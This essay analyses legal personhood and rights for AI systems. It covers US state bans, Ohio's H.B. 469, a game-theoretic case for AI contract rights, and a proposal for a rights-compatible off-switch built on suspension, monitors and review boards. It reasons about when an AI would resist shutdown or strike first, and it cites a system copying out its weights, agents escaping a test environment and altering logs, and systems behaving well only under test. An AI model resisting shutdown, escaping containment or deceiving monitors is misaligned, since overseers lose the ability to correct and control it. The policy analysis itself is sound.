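One difficulty is that the law does not apply this test to human beings. A newborn baby and a patient in a permanent coma are natural persons, and nobody checks whether they have a unified experience that lasts. If the law protects them because they are human, then species matters as well as consciousness, and *Here on the threshold of an AI “rights monster”* (Hoel, 2026) rejects ruling out AI merely because it runs on silicon. The argument behind the test is still a good reason not to treat today's systems as natural persons. It is weaker as a permanent rule, because a future system might have one continuous memory and no copies.

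The second route is to make an AI system a juristic person, like a company, for convenience. Hoel and Aguirre predict a slippery slope, because people attribute feelings to AI systems far more readily than to companies, and AI systems can argue for their own rights. If AI systems could vote, they could outnumber human voters by copying themselves. A more immediate worry is that an AI agent in charge of a company in the United States could immediately use all the rights that companies there have gradually acquired, including the right to spend money on elections.

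Bayern's point that the powers are separable is the natural answer to this. Companies have owned property for centuries without getting the vote, so a legislature could let an AI-run company sign contracts and forbid it to make political donations. But in *Citizens United* (2010), the Supreme Court overrode an act of Congress to recognise American companies' right to spend money on elections. Courts might therefore extend an AI-run company's powers beyond those the legislature chose to grant. However, the court based its decision largely on the rights of the citizens who associate through a company, so a later court could treat a company without people differently. The risk that limited powers will lead to wider ones is real, but smaller than Hoel and Aguirre suggest.

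Hoel and Aguirre recommend that lawmakers avoid the first steps towards AI rights, keep natural persons in control of AI systems, and require registration and decisions that a court can read, so that nobody can use an AI system to avoid liability. The A-corp already has the register and a human owner, but it lacks human control because its owner hands the key to an AI manager.

Their remaining recommendation is to build AI that is very unlikely to be conscious. *Qualiaphobic artificial neural networks (and why to build them)* (Hoel, 2026) calls such systems "qualiaphobic", from "qualia", the philosophical term for the felt qualities of experience. One method is to make a system's design more like a lookup table, which matches each input to a stored answer. Most theories of consciousness depend on what happens inside a system, and almost nothing happens inside a lookup table. A second method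 is to break up any processes that might unify an experience, and a third is to make the design fail the conditions set by the most popular theories.

If this method worked, refusing rights to AI would be much easier to defend, and nobody would need to worry about AI suffering. But a lookup table that answered as well as a modern chatbot would be far too large to build. Engineers would have to stop short of one, and nobody knows yet how much ability a system would lose as they made it more like a lookup table. The method also cannot exclude theories that judge consciousness by behaviour alone. Hoel considers those theories badly flawed, and many philosophers would agree, but his argument does not prove them false.

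### State laws against AI personhood

At least four US states explicitly prohibit AI personhood, by Hoel and Aguirre's count. Idaho passed its law in 2022, North Dakota in 2023 and Utah in 2024, and Tennessee has since passed one too. Idaho and North Dakota also deny personhood to animals, inanimate objects and parts of the environment, and Utah's list extends to bodies of water, plants and the weather. Legislators in these three states also wanted to block legal personhood for rivers and lakes, which environmental campaigners had been seeking.

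Laws that forbid AI personhood may not stop an AI agent from running a company. In Delaware's plan, the AIC is the legal person and the AI agent only manages it. Nay argued in 2023 that existing law in several states does not clearly prevent this arrangement. AI agents could therefore still sign contracts through a company in a state with such a ban.

The Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 469* would close that gap. Representative Thaddeus Claggett introduced the bill in the 2025–2026 session, and it will lapse if it has not passed when the session ends. It would:

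- forbid AI systems to be legal persons, own property or marry
- make void any appointment of an AI system as an officer, director or manager of a company
- make the owner or user responsible for harm that an AI system causes, and the developer liable for defects
- let victims pursue a parent company that deliberately underfunded an AI subsidiary to avoid paying damages
- declare AI systems "nonsentient entities for all purposes" under Ohio law

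In the heating example, the ban on AI managers would rule out the AI-run company, and the residents would claim the full $1 million from the owner. They might still not recover the full amount if the owner were an ordinary company with little money, unless they could prove that somebody had underfunded the company on purpose.

Supporters of such laws mainly want to keep power and responsibility with people. *The Personhood Predicament*, from the law firm Paul Weiss, describes the aim as preventing AI systems from holding rights equivalent to a human's. The marriage clause, which attracted most of the publicity, addresses Claggett's concern that an AI system might acquire a spouse's powers, such as making medical or financial decisions for someone. On the other side, *Should AIs be people too?* (Brakel, 2026) names several groups that want legal personhood for AI, including the Sentience Institute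 and the United Foundation for AI Rights.

Some critics of the Ohio bill oppose AI personhood but object to the bill's declaration that AI is not sentient. A legislature can decide who may own property, because ownership exists only through law, but it cannot decide factual questions such as whether an AI system has experiences or whether fish feel pain. The scientific question about AI is open. Hoel, who opposes AI personhood, reports that the latest attempt to combine many theories of consciousness gives a probability from 1% to 80%, depending on the assumptions.

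Ohio's ban on AI personhood would already spare judges most arguments about a chatbot's feelings, since something that is not a legal person cannot bring a case. Declaring that AI is not sentient would add little to that protection. It would also add nothing to the rules on liability, because an owner would pay for damage whether or not the software could feel anything. The declaration's main effect would be to make Ohio's courts and officials ignore any good evidence of AI suffering that later appeared, until the legislature changed the law. Idaho's statute denies AI personhood without taking a position on consciousness, and Ohio could do the same while keeping its stricter rules on owners and managers.

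## Whether AI rights would restrict the power to switch AI off

People who favour rights for AI systems have three main reasons. Some think a system might come to have moral status. Some think rights would make powerful systems less dangerous to people, whether or not the systems feel anything. Others fear disorder if systems act like persons but the law keeps treating them as objects. These reasons support different rights, and only some of those rights would limit the use of an off-switch. An off-switch here means a way to suspend a system reversibly, keeping its state and its weights (the numbers a model learns in training).

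### Possible moral status

Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, treats Claude's moral status as an open question. Its *Exploring model welfare* describes a research programme on the subject. Claude's constitution, which Anthropic uses to train the model, states that the company is "not sure whether Claude is a moral patient", meaning a being with moral status. Anthropic has acted on this uncertainty in small ways. The L.A. Times' *If we say AIs deserve rights, it could start to believe it* reports that the company lets some models end abusive conversations and held a "retirement interview" with an old model to learn its views.

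Jeff Sebo, a philosopher, and Robert Long defend this kind of caution, arguing that people owe some moral consideration to any being with a non-negligible chance of being conscious, and that some AI systems will have such a chance by 2030. Eric Schwitzgebel, another philosopher, argues that two beings can deserve different treatment only if they differ in some relevant way, and that being artificial is not in itself a relevant difference. *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (Alexander and Simon, 2026) reports that Schwitzgebel rejects the idea that people may delete an AI person because it has a backup or because they created it. But he makes an exception for an emergency in which other lives are at stake.

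Moral status alone would not forbid every shutdown. A vet may put down a dog that has mauled a child, even though the dog has moral status and nobody may torture it.

Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, thinks Anthropic's approach is dangerous. In *A warning about 'model welfare'* (2026), he calls its reasoning circular because the company trains Claude to express uncertainty about its inner life, and people then take that uncertainty as a sign that it has one. This is a good reason not to treat Claude's own words as evidence, but it does not show that Claude lacks experiences. If a model were trained to deny having experiences, its denials would be just as uninformative.

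Suleyman also argues that consciousness very likely depends on biology, because it probably evolved to help organisms stay alive. He accepts that the science is unsettled, which fits poorly with his flat statement that AI systems are not conscious. In a later post described by the L.A. Times, he said he would change his mind if new evidence emerged, and would call for a halt to AI development if consciousness began to appear in training.

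Pope Leo XIV published an encyclical in May 2026 arguing that AI can never be human, according to the same newspaper. That claim would not settle whether an AI system could suffer, since dogs can suffer without being human. The newspaper interprets the Pope as also dismissing the idea that AI could be conscious. Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, spoke beside him at the launch and presented the company's contrary findings about Claude.

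Some of this dispute concerns how companies choose to train their models. Suleyman predicted in 2025 that AI that merely seems conscious was inevitable. The neuroscientist Anil Seth replied that it was a "design choice", as Fortune's *Microsoft AI CEO Suleyman is worried about AI psychosis* (2025) reports. Suleyman now wants companies to keep speculation about a model's inner life out of its training and publish it separately for review. Companies could do this without first agreeing on whether AI is conscious.

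### Property and contracts as a safety measure

Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, set moral status aside. They imagine an AI system that is roughly as capable as a person, can plan ahead, and has goals somewhat different from its owner's. The law treats it as property, so its owner may switch it off or retrain it, and will want to because a system that shares 80% of the owner's goals is worth more than one that shares 40%. A system that expects this has a reason to strike first, which gives people a reason to switch it off sooner.

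Salib and Goldstein model the relationship between people and AI as a game in which each side either attacks the other or does not. An attack by people includes shutting down or retraining the AI, so ordinary use of the off-switch counts as an attack. An attack by the AI is anything that permanently stops people from pursuing their goals. The payoffs in the game are illustrative, and only their relative size matters.

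| Outcome | Without rights | With contract rights |
|---|---|---|
| Neither side attacks | 3,000 each | More than 5,000 each, if trade lasts long enough |
| Only one side attacks | 5,000 for the attacker, 0 for the other | The same |
| Both sides attack | 1,000 each | The same |

Without rights, each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does. Attacking yields 1,000 instead of 0 if the other side attacks, and 5,000 instead of 3,000 if the other side does nothing. In this prisoner's dilemma, both sides therefore attack and get 1,000 each, although each would get 3,000 if neither attacked.

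Salib and Goldstein do not think a right not to be switched off would reliably solve the problem on its own. People could still make the AI work for them, but they would have to treat it better, which would transfer some value to it. The AI must get more than 1,000 in value, or it would do better to fight. People must keep more than 3,000, or they would do better to leave the AI alone, which would give it the chance to attack. Both conditions can hold if the total is 5,000, but not if it is 3,999. People would also lose something every time they respected the right, so the AI would expect them to withdraw it eventually.

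Contracts create value instead of only transferring it. An AI might design a vaccine in exchange for computing time, and both sides would gain. If each trade is worth 3 to each side, then after 1,667 trades each has 5,001, slightly more than it could have won with a successful surprise attack. The AI would also need property rights, to keep what it earned, and a right to sue over deliberate harm, so that people could not get better terms by threatening to delete it.

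The right to sue would somewhat limit use of the off-switch, because an owner who deleted a system for no good reason might owe damages. But Salib and Goldstein want people to keep the switch. They argue that even one that works only some of the time helps keep the peace, because it makes conflict riskier for the AI.

Contract rights make peace possible but do not guarantee it, because if either side expects an attack, attacking is still its best choice. If a lifetime of trade is worth 5,001 to the AI, the AI should trade only if it is more than 99.9% sure that people will not attack. If trade is worth 10,000, it needs to be only about 17% sure. Salib and Goldstein therefore want people to grant these rights while AI systems are still weak, to show by making a sacrifice that they intend to trade.

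### When trade stops paying

The 1,667 trades matter little if the AI does not expect to complete them. Salib and Goldstein ignore discounting, which means valuing later gains less, and suggest that including it would generally just raise the number of trades needed. With enough discounting, however, no number of trades would be enough. On their figures, the expected value of trade falls below 5,000 if trade has more than a 0.06% chance of ending after each exchange, or about 20% a year at one trade a day. An AI that expects its company to replace it within months would have little reason to wait for the gains from trade.

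People must also have something to sell. A lawyer who bills $1,000 an hour could do a tax return in half an hour, but paying an accountant $300 is cheaper than losing $500 of legal work. Similarly, an AI that was better than people at everything might still hire them to maintain its servers if doing the work itself would use scarce computer chips it needed for something more valuable. This works because people do not need advanced chips to live. If energy were the scarce resource, people would compete with the AI for it, and the AI might do better to take it all.

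Salib and Goldstein accept that trade would also fail to protect humans from an AI that could defeat humanity with almost no losses. Rights might help a system become that powerful, since it could spend its earnings on chips, weapons or political influence. Salib and Goldstein would therefore forbid AI systems to improve themselves without human oversight, and would not give them rights to privacy or to copy themselves. Enforcing those rules would probably require the power to stop a system that broke them, so the safety case for contract rights seems to depend on keeping an off-switch.

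The evidence that trade promotes peace comes from studies of humans. Salib and Goldstein cite Indian cities with a history of trade between Hindus and Muslims, which have less religious violence today, and an experiment in which Israelis who received stocks to trade became more likely to vote for peace. These findings are weak evidence about AI because an AI, unlike a human, could copy itself quickly.

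### The case from legal order

Alexander and Simon fear that the legal status of future AI systems may differ from the status that the systems and many people think they should have. They point to nomadic peoples whom states failed to recognise as persons before the law, which led to serious injustice and sometimes armed conflict. The comparison is imperfect, because nomads were always people and nobody knows whether an AI system would care about its status.

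A more practical argument for giving AI systems legal status is that a court cannot fine a system that owns nothing or bar it from a trade it has no right to practise. Salib and Goldstein argue that rights to own property and make contracts would give AI systems something to lose. But a legislature could grant those rights by making AI systems juristic persons, without giving them a right to keep running.

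### The objection that rights would hinder shutdown

Alexander and Simon name four prominent people who worry that rights would interfere with a mandatory off-switch: Suleyman, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, Yuval Noah Harari and the physicist Max Tegmark. In December 2025 Bengio told *The Guardian* that AI was showing signs of self-preservation and that people should be ready to pull the plug. Harari and Tegmark warned at Davos in January 2026 against granting rights to robots and then building superintelligence. Tegmark also coordinated a declaration calling for a ban on AI personhood.

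This objection does not depend on whether AI can be conscious. Bengio and Simon helped write a 2023 paper that found no obvious technical barrier to building systems with the features that leading scientific theories associate with consciousness. Someone could believe that an AI system might suffer and still think that giving it a right to keep running is too dangerous.

If AI systems had rights, an official who wanted to stop one might have to persuade a court first. Suleyman is more concerned about how the systems would behave. He expects a system that believes it has rights to be harder to control, and he cites an incident in which about 1,200 AI agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages, broke out of their test environment and altered logs to hide it. He asks readers to imagine that the agents had also believed people were violating their rights. But the agents did all this to get a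 better score on a test, so the incident shows that containment can fail badly but doesn't show that a belief in rights would make it worse.

Suleyman also thinks the decision would be irreversible. Mint's *Will have disastrous impact on humanity* quotes him: "Once opened, it will not be possible to close this door". Salib and Goldstein reply that if an AI system did something frightening, people would unite to take its rights away. They might be right about a failed attack, but they assume that people would still be able to act.

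His alternative is to build less independent systems. *If this is how AI is developed*, in Tom's Guide, quotes another essay in which he writes that Microsoft will "happily trade some autonomy for control". That would reduce the need for an off-switch, but it would not help if a competitor made the opposite choice.

### Rights as a shield for companies

Birhane, van Dijk and Pasquale object instead that rights for machines could shield the companies that make them. They also think that machines are not the kind of thing that can have rights, and that the debate distracts from people whom AI already harms, for instance through surveillance.

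A company could use an AI system's rights to resist an order to switch the system off. Suppose a regulator orders a company to suspend a system that earns $10 million a day. Today the company can defend only its own rights. If the system were legally a natural person, the company could also pay lawyers to argue that the order violated the system's liberty. Each day of delay would be worth $10 million to the company, whether or not the system wished to keep running.

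The critique is strongest against rights that a company can exercise on a system's behalf. It is weaker against Salib and Goldstein's proposal, under which an AI could keep its own earnings and refuse to work, because those rights would cost the company money. A law could also keep the owner liable for harm whatever rights the system held. Even if companies might abuse a right, some AI system might still deserve it.

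### Alexander and Simon's reply

In October 2026, Heather Alexander and Jonathan Simon argued, mainly from American law, that even an AI system with a fundamental right to continued existence could have a mandatory off-switch. They do not seek rights for current systems, which they think do not meet the leading criteria for natural personhood, and they do not advocate building systems that would. They accept that a ban on such systems might be "plan A", and offer a "plan B" in case someone builds one anyway.

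They begin with AI systems that are merely juristic persons. In their view, these raise no new problem, because a state can dissolve the companies it creates. This is broadly right, but dissolving an AI-run company does not stop the software, which could keep running on a server elsewhere. The state would also need power over the computers that run it, and because their owners have property rights, even this simple case involves some legal process.

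For natural persons, the argument depends on the difference between suspension and deletion. Deletion destroys the system, but a suspended system can later continue from where it stopped if the operator keeps its weights and current state. Alexander and Simon argue that suspension restricts only the system's liberty, which the law routinely limits. They compare it to dreamless sleep, except that sleeping people still age.

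This premise is plausible, and Anthropic already does something similar by promising to keep the weights of its publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists. *The alignment problem is upstream of the model* notes that the company cited models' attempts to avoid shutdown as part of the reason. But Alexander and Simon go too far in suggesting that a suspended system gives up no future opportunities. If it wakes after ten years, its contracts will have expired and the people it worked with may have died. A long suspension can therefore do harm even if the system never experiences it.

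Their next premise is that the law already allows reversible limits on a person's liberty to protect other people. Officials can quarantine someone with a dangerous infection, judges can detain a suspect before trial, and courts can commit someone to hospital because of a severe mental illness. Detention takes away part of a person's life, so if the law permits that, suspending a system that loses less should be easier to justify. Courts also normally prefer the least restrictive measure that works, which favours suspension over deletion.

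These precedents also limit the state's power. The US Supreme Court requires "clear and convincing" evidence before a court commits someone to hospital. For an AI system, the only evidence might be a monitor's estimate that the system is becoming dangerous. Alexander and Simon admit that relying on such predictions may be the most controversial part of their proposal.

The final premise is that fair procedures can govern when an AI is switched off. A specialised AI without rights would monitor systems and suspend any that showed signs of danger. A board of humans and AI persons would then decide whether to restore the suspended system. An agent the system had chosen in advance would speak for it, and the system could appeal. American courts could use the balancing test from *Mathews v. Eldridge* to decide how much procedure the system was owed.

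Alexander and Simon also think rights could make a system more willing to accept suspension. Suppose a system values staying active at 100 and has a 30% chance of escaping if it resists, so resisting is worth 30 to it. It will resist deletion, which is worth 0, but accept a suspension with a 50% chance of return, which is worth 50.

The promise works best on systems that monitors have suspected by mistake. A system that really has dangerous goals would still resist, because it would know that the board was unlikely to restore it without retraining, and it might place almost no value on its life after retraining. Salib and Goldstein's doubts about whether people would keep such promises also apply here. Alexander and Simon respond to this problem in a companion paper, arguing that only the irrevocable rights of a natural person may be enough to secure cooperation.

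The proposed criteria for personhood include a strong tendency to act morally, so a system that nobody could align would probably not qualify and would have no right to resist suspension. This safeguard works only if officials can recognise such a system, and a dangerous system that detected it was being tested might behave well enough to qualify.

### An urgent halt

Suppose a future AI system that the law recognises as a natural person runs a region's electricity network, and a monitor detects that it is sending its own weights to an outside server. Under Alexander and Simon's proposal, the monitor could suspend the system immediately, with a hearing afterwards, as in an emergency quarantine. If the legislature had authorised this in advance, the system's rights would not delay the suspension.

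After the halt, the rights would require the operators to save the system's state, record the reason for the halt and bring the case to the board. Cutting the power could destroy whatever the system held only in working memory, so the operators should save its state regularly. If they had no time to save the latest state, the danger to human life would normally justify the loss.

A formal hearing could also prolong a suspension caused by a false alarm. If the monitor raised 20 alarms a year, 19 of them false, and each hearing took three days, false alarms would keep the system suspended for 57 days a year. If the system had no rights, engineers could restart it as soon as they found that an alarm was false. The law should therefore let the operators and the system's agent end a suspension early if they agree that the alarm was false and an independent engineer confirms it. The independent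 check is needed because both may want the system running again.

### A suspension with no end date

If the board finds that the system did try to escape, and nobody knows how to correct its goals, the suspension might never end. Alexander and Simon accept that this would be equivalent to deletion. They suggest regular reviews at which the government has to justify continuing the suspension, perhaps by showing that no new technique would make the system safe without harming its autonomy.

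The government might be able to show this every year for 30 years, in which case the system would get 30 fair hearings but remain suspended the whole time. Alexander and Simon do not fully resolve this problem, because they also allow for permanent confinement in some cases. A court that took the right to continued existence seriously might eventually order a release, so the objection that rights would hinder shutdown becomes stronger the longer a suspension lasts.

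Repeated reviews also put people at risk. If a board has a 2% chance of wrongly releasing a dangerous system at each annual review, the chance that it will do so at least once in 20 years is about 33%. Requiring the system's agent to prove that the system is safe would lower that risk but make permanent suspension more likely. The board could instead restore the system in stages, starting on a computer with no outside connection, though even this might not be safe with a very capable system.

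### A system running as thousands of copies

Suppose the system runs as 10,000 copies, each managing part of the network. If every copy counted as a separate person and each hearing took two hours, a board that sat for 120 hours a month would need about 14 years to hear all the cases. Lawyers could group similar cases, but a system trying to delay its suspension would have a reason to make more copies.

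Treating all the copies as one person would solve this at first. Salib and Goldstein think it reasonable to treat copies as a single decision-maker if they have identical goals and can coordinate. One order could then suspend them all, and deleting an exact duplicate would destroy nothing unique. But the copies would build up different memories, and after a year some might be dangerous and others not.

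Alexander and Simon reduce the problem by requiring a persistent identity for natural personhood. They think a robot that stores all its memory and does all its thinking inside one body, with no backup, would be easier to recognise as an individual. Like Hoel and Aguirre, they doubt that today's language models have a persistent identity. A system of 10,000 copies might therefore not qualify as a person. If the law did recognise the copies, quarantine would be a better model than separate trials, because officials can quarantine a whole ship and then examine the passengers individually.

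### Storage, reviewers and the courts

Storing one suspended system would probably be cheap. If its weights took up four terabytes and storage cost $20 per terabyte a month, the bill would be $80 a month. If 10,000 copies shared those weights but each had 100 gigabytes of its own memories, the total would be about $20,000 a month. If each copy had also altered its weights, the total would be at least $800,000 a month. A legislature would have to decide who pays, especially if the company that made the system goes bankrupt.

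The greater danger is that someone might steal the stored weights and run the system again. Alexander and Simon write that a suspended system poses no risk to others, but this is true only while the storage is secure. An archive of highly dangerous systems would be an attractive target for criminals and foreign governments. A court might sometimes have to allow deletion for that reason, though the system's agent would have good grounds to contest it.

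The choice of reviewers is just as difficult. AI members of the board might understand the system better than the humans, but they might also share its flaws or rule leniently to set a precedent that would benefit them. The human members might approve whatever the monitor recommended, as reviewers of automated decisions often do. A government could test the board with invented cases, as the benefits agency tests its clerks. It should also bar the company that made the system from choosing the system's agent, because the company could use that agent to protect its income.

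Courts could cause delay even if the first halt was immediate. If an AI system were legally a natural person, it would presumably have the right of habeas corpus when suspended, which lets a detained person ask a judge to review the detention. The US Constitution allows the government to suspend that right only in cases of rebellion or invasion, so Congress could not simply pass a law forbidding judges to consider the system's release. A judge who misunderstood the danger might order a restart, and the government would have to appeal before the system was running again.

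Alexander and Simon want the whole arrangement to remain open to challenge in court and through democratic politics. That is normal for a law that restricts liberty, but it means the off-switch rule could change. Companies already challenge laws in court, as xAI did in Colorado. An AI person with money could bring similar cases, fund sympathetic groups and hire lobbyists.

A legislature could grant AI systems property rights but forbid them political spending, as Salib and Goldstein suggest. They point out that foreign companies and non-citizens have secure contracts in the United States without full political rights. Even after *Citizens United*, the ban would be easier to maintain for a juristic person than for a natural person, whose claim to free speech would be much stronger.

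Some political pressure against switching AI off would exist even if AI had no rights. Claude Opus 3 had gained a fan base by the time it approached retirement, according to *The AI welfare movement's uncertainty principle*. These fans can vote and could campaign against switching off a model they like, even in a state that bans AI personhood.
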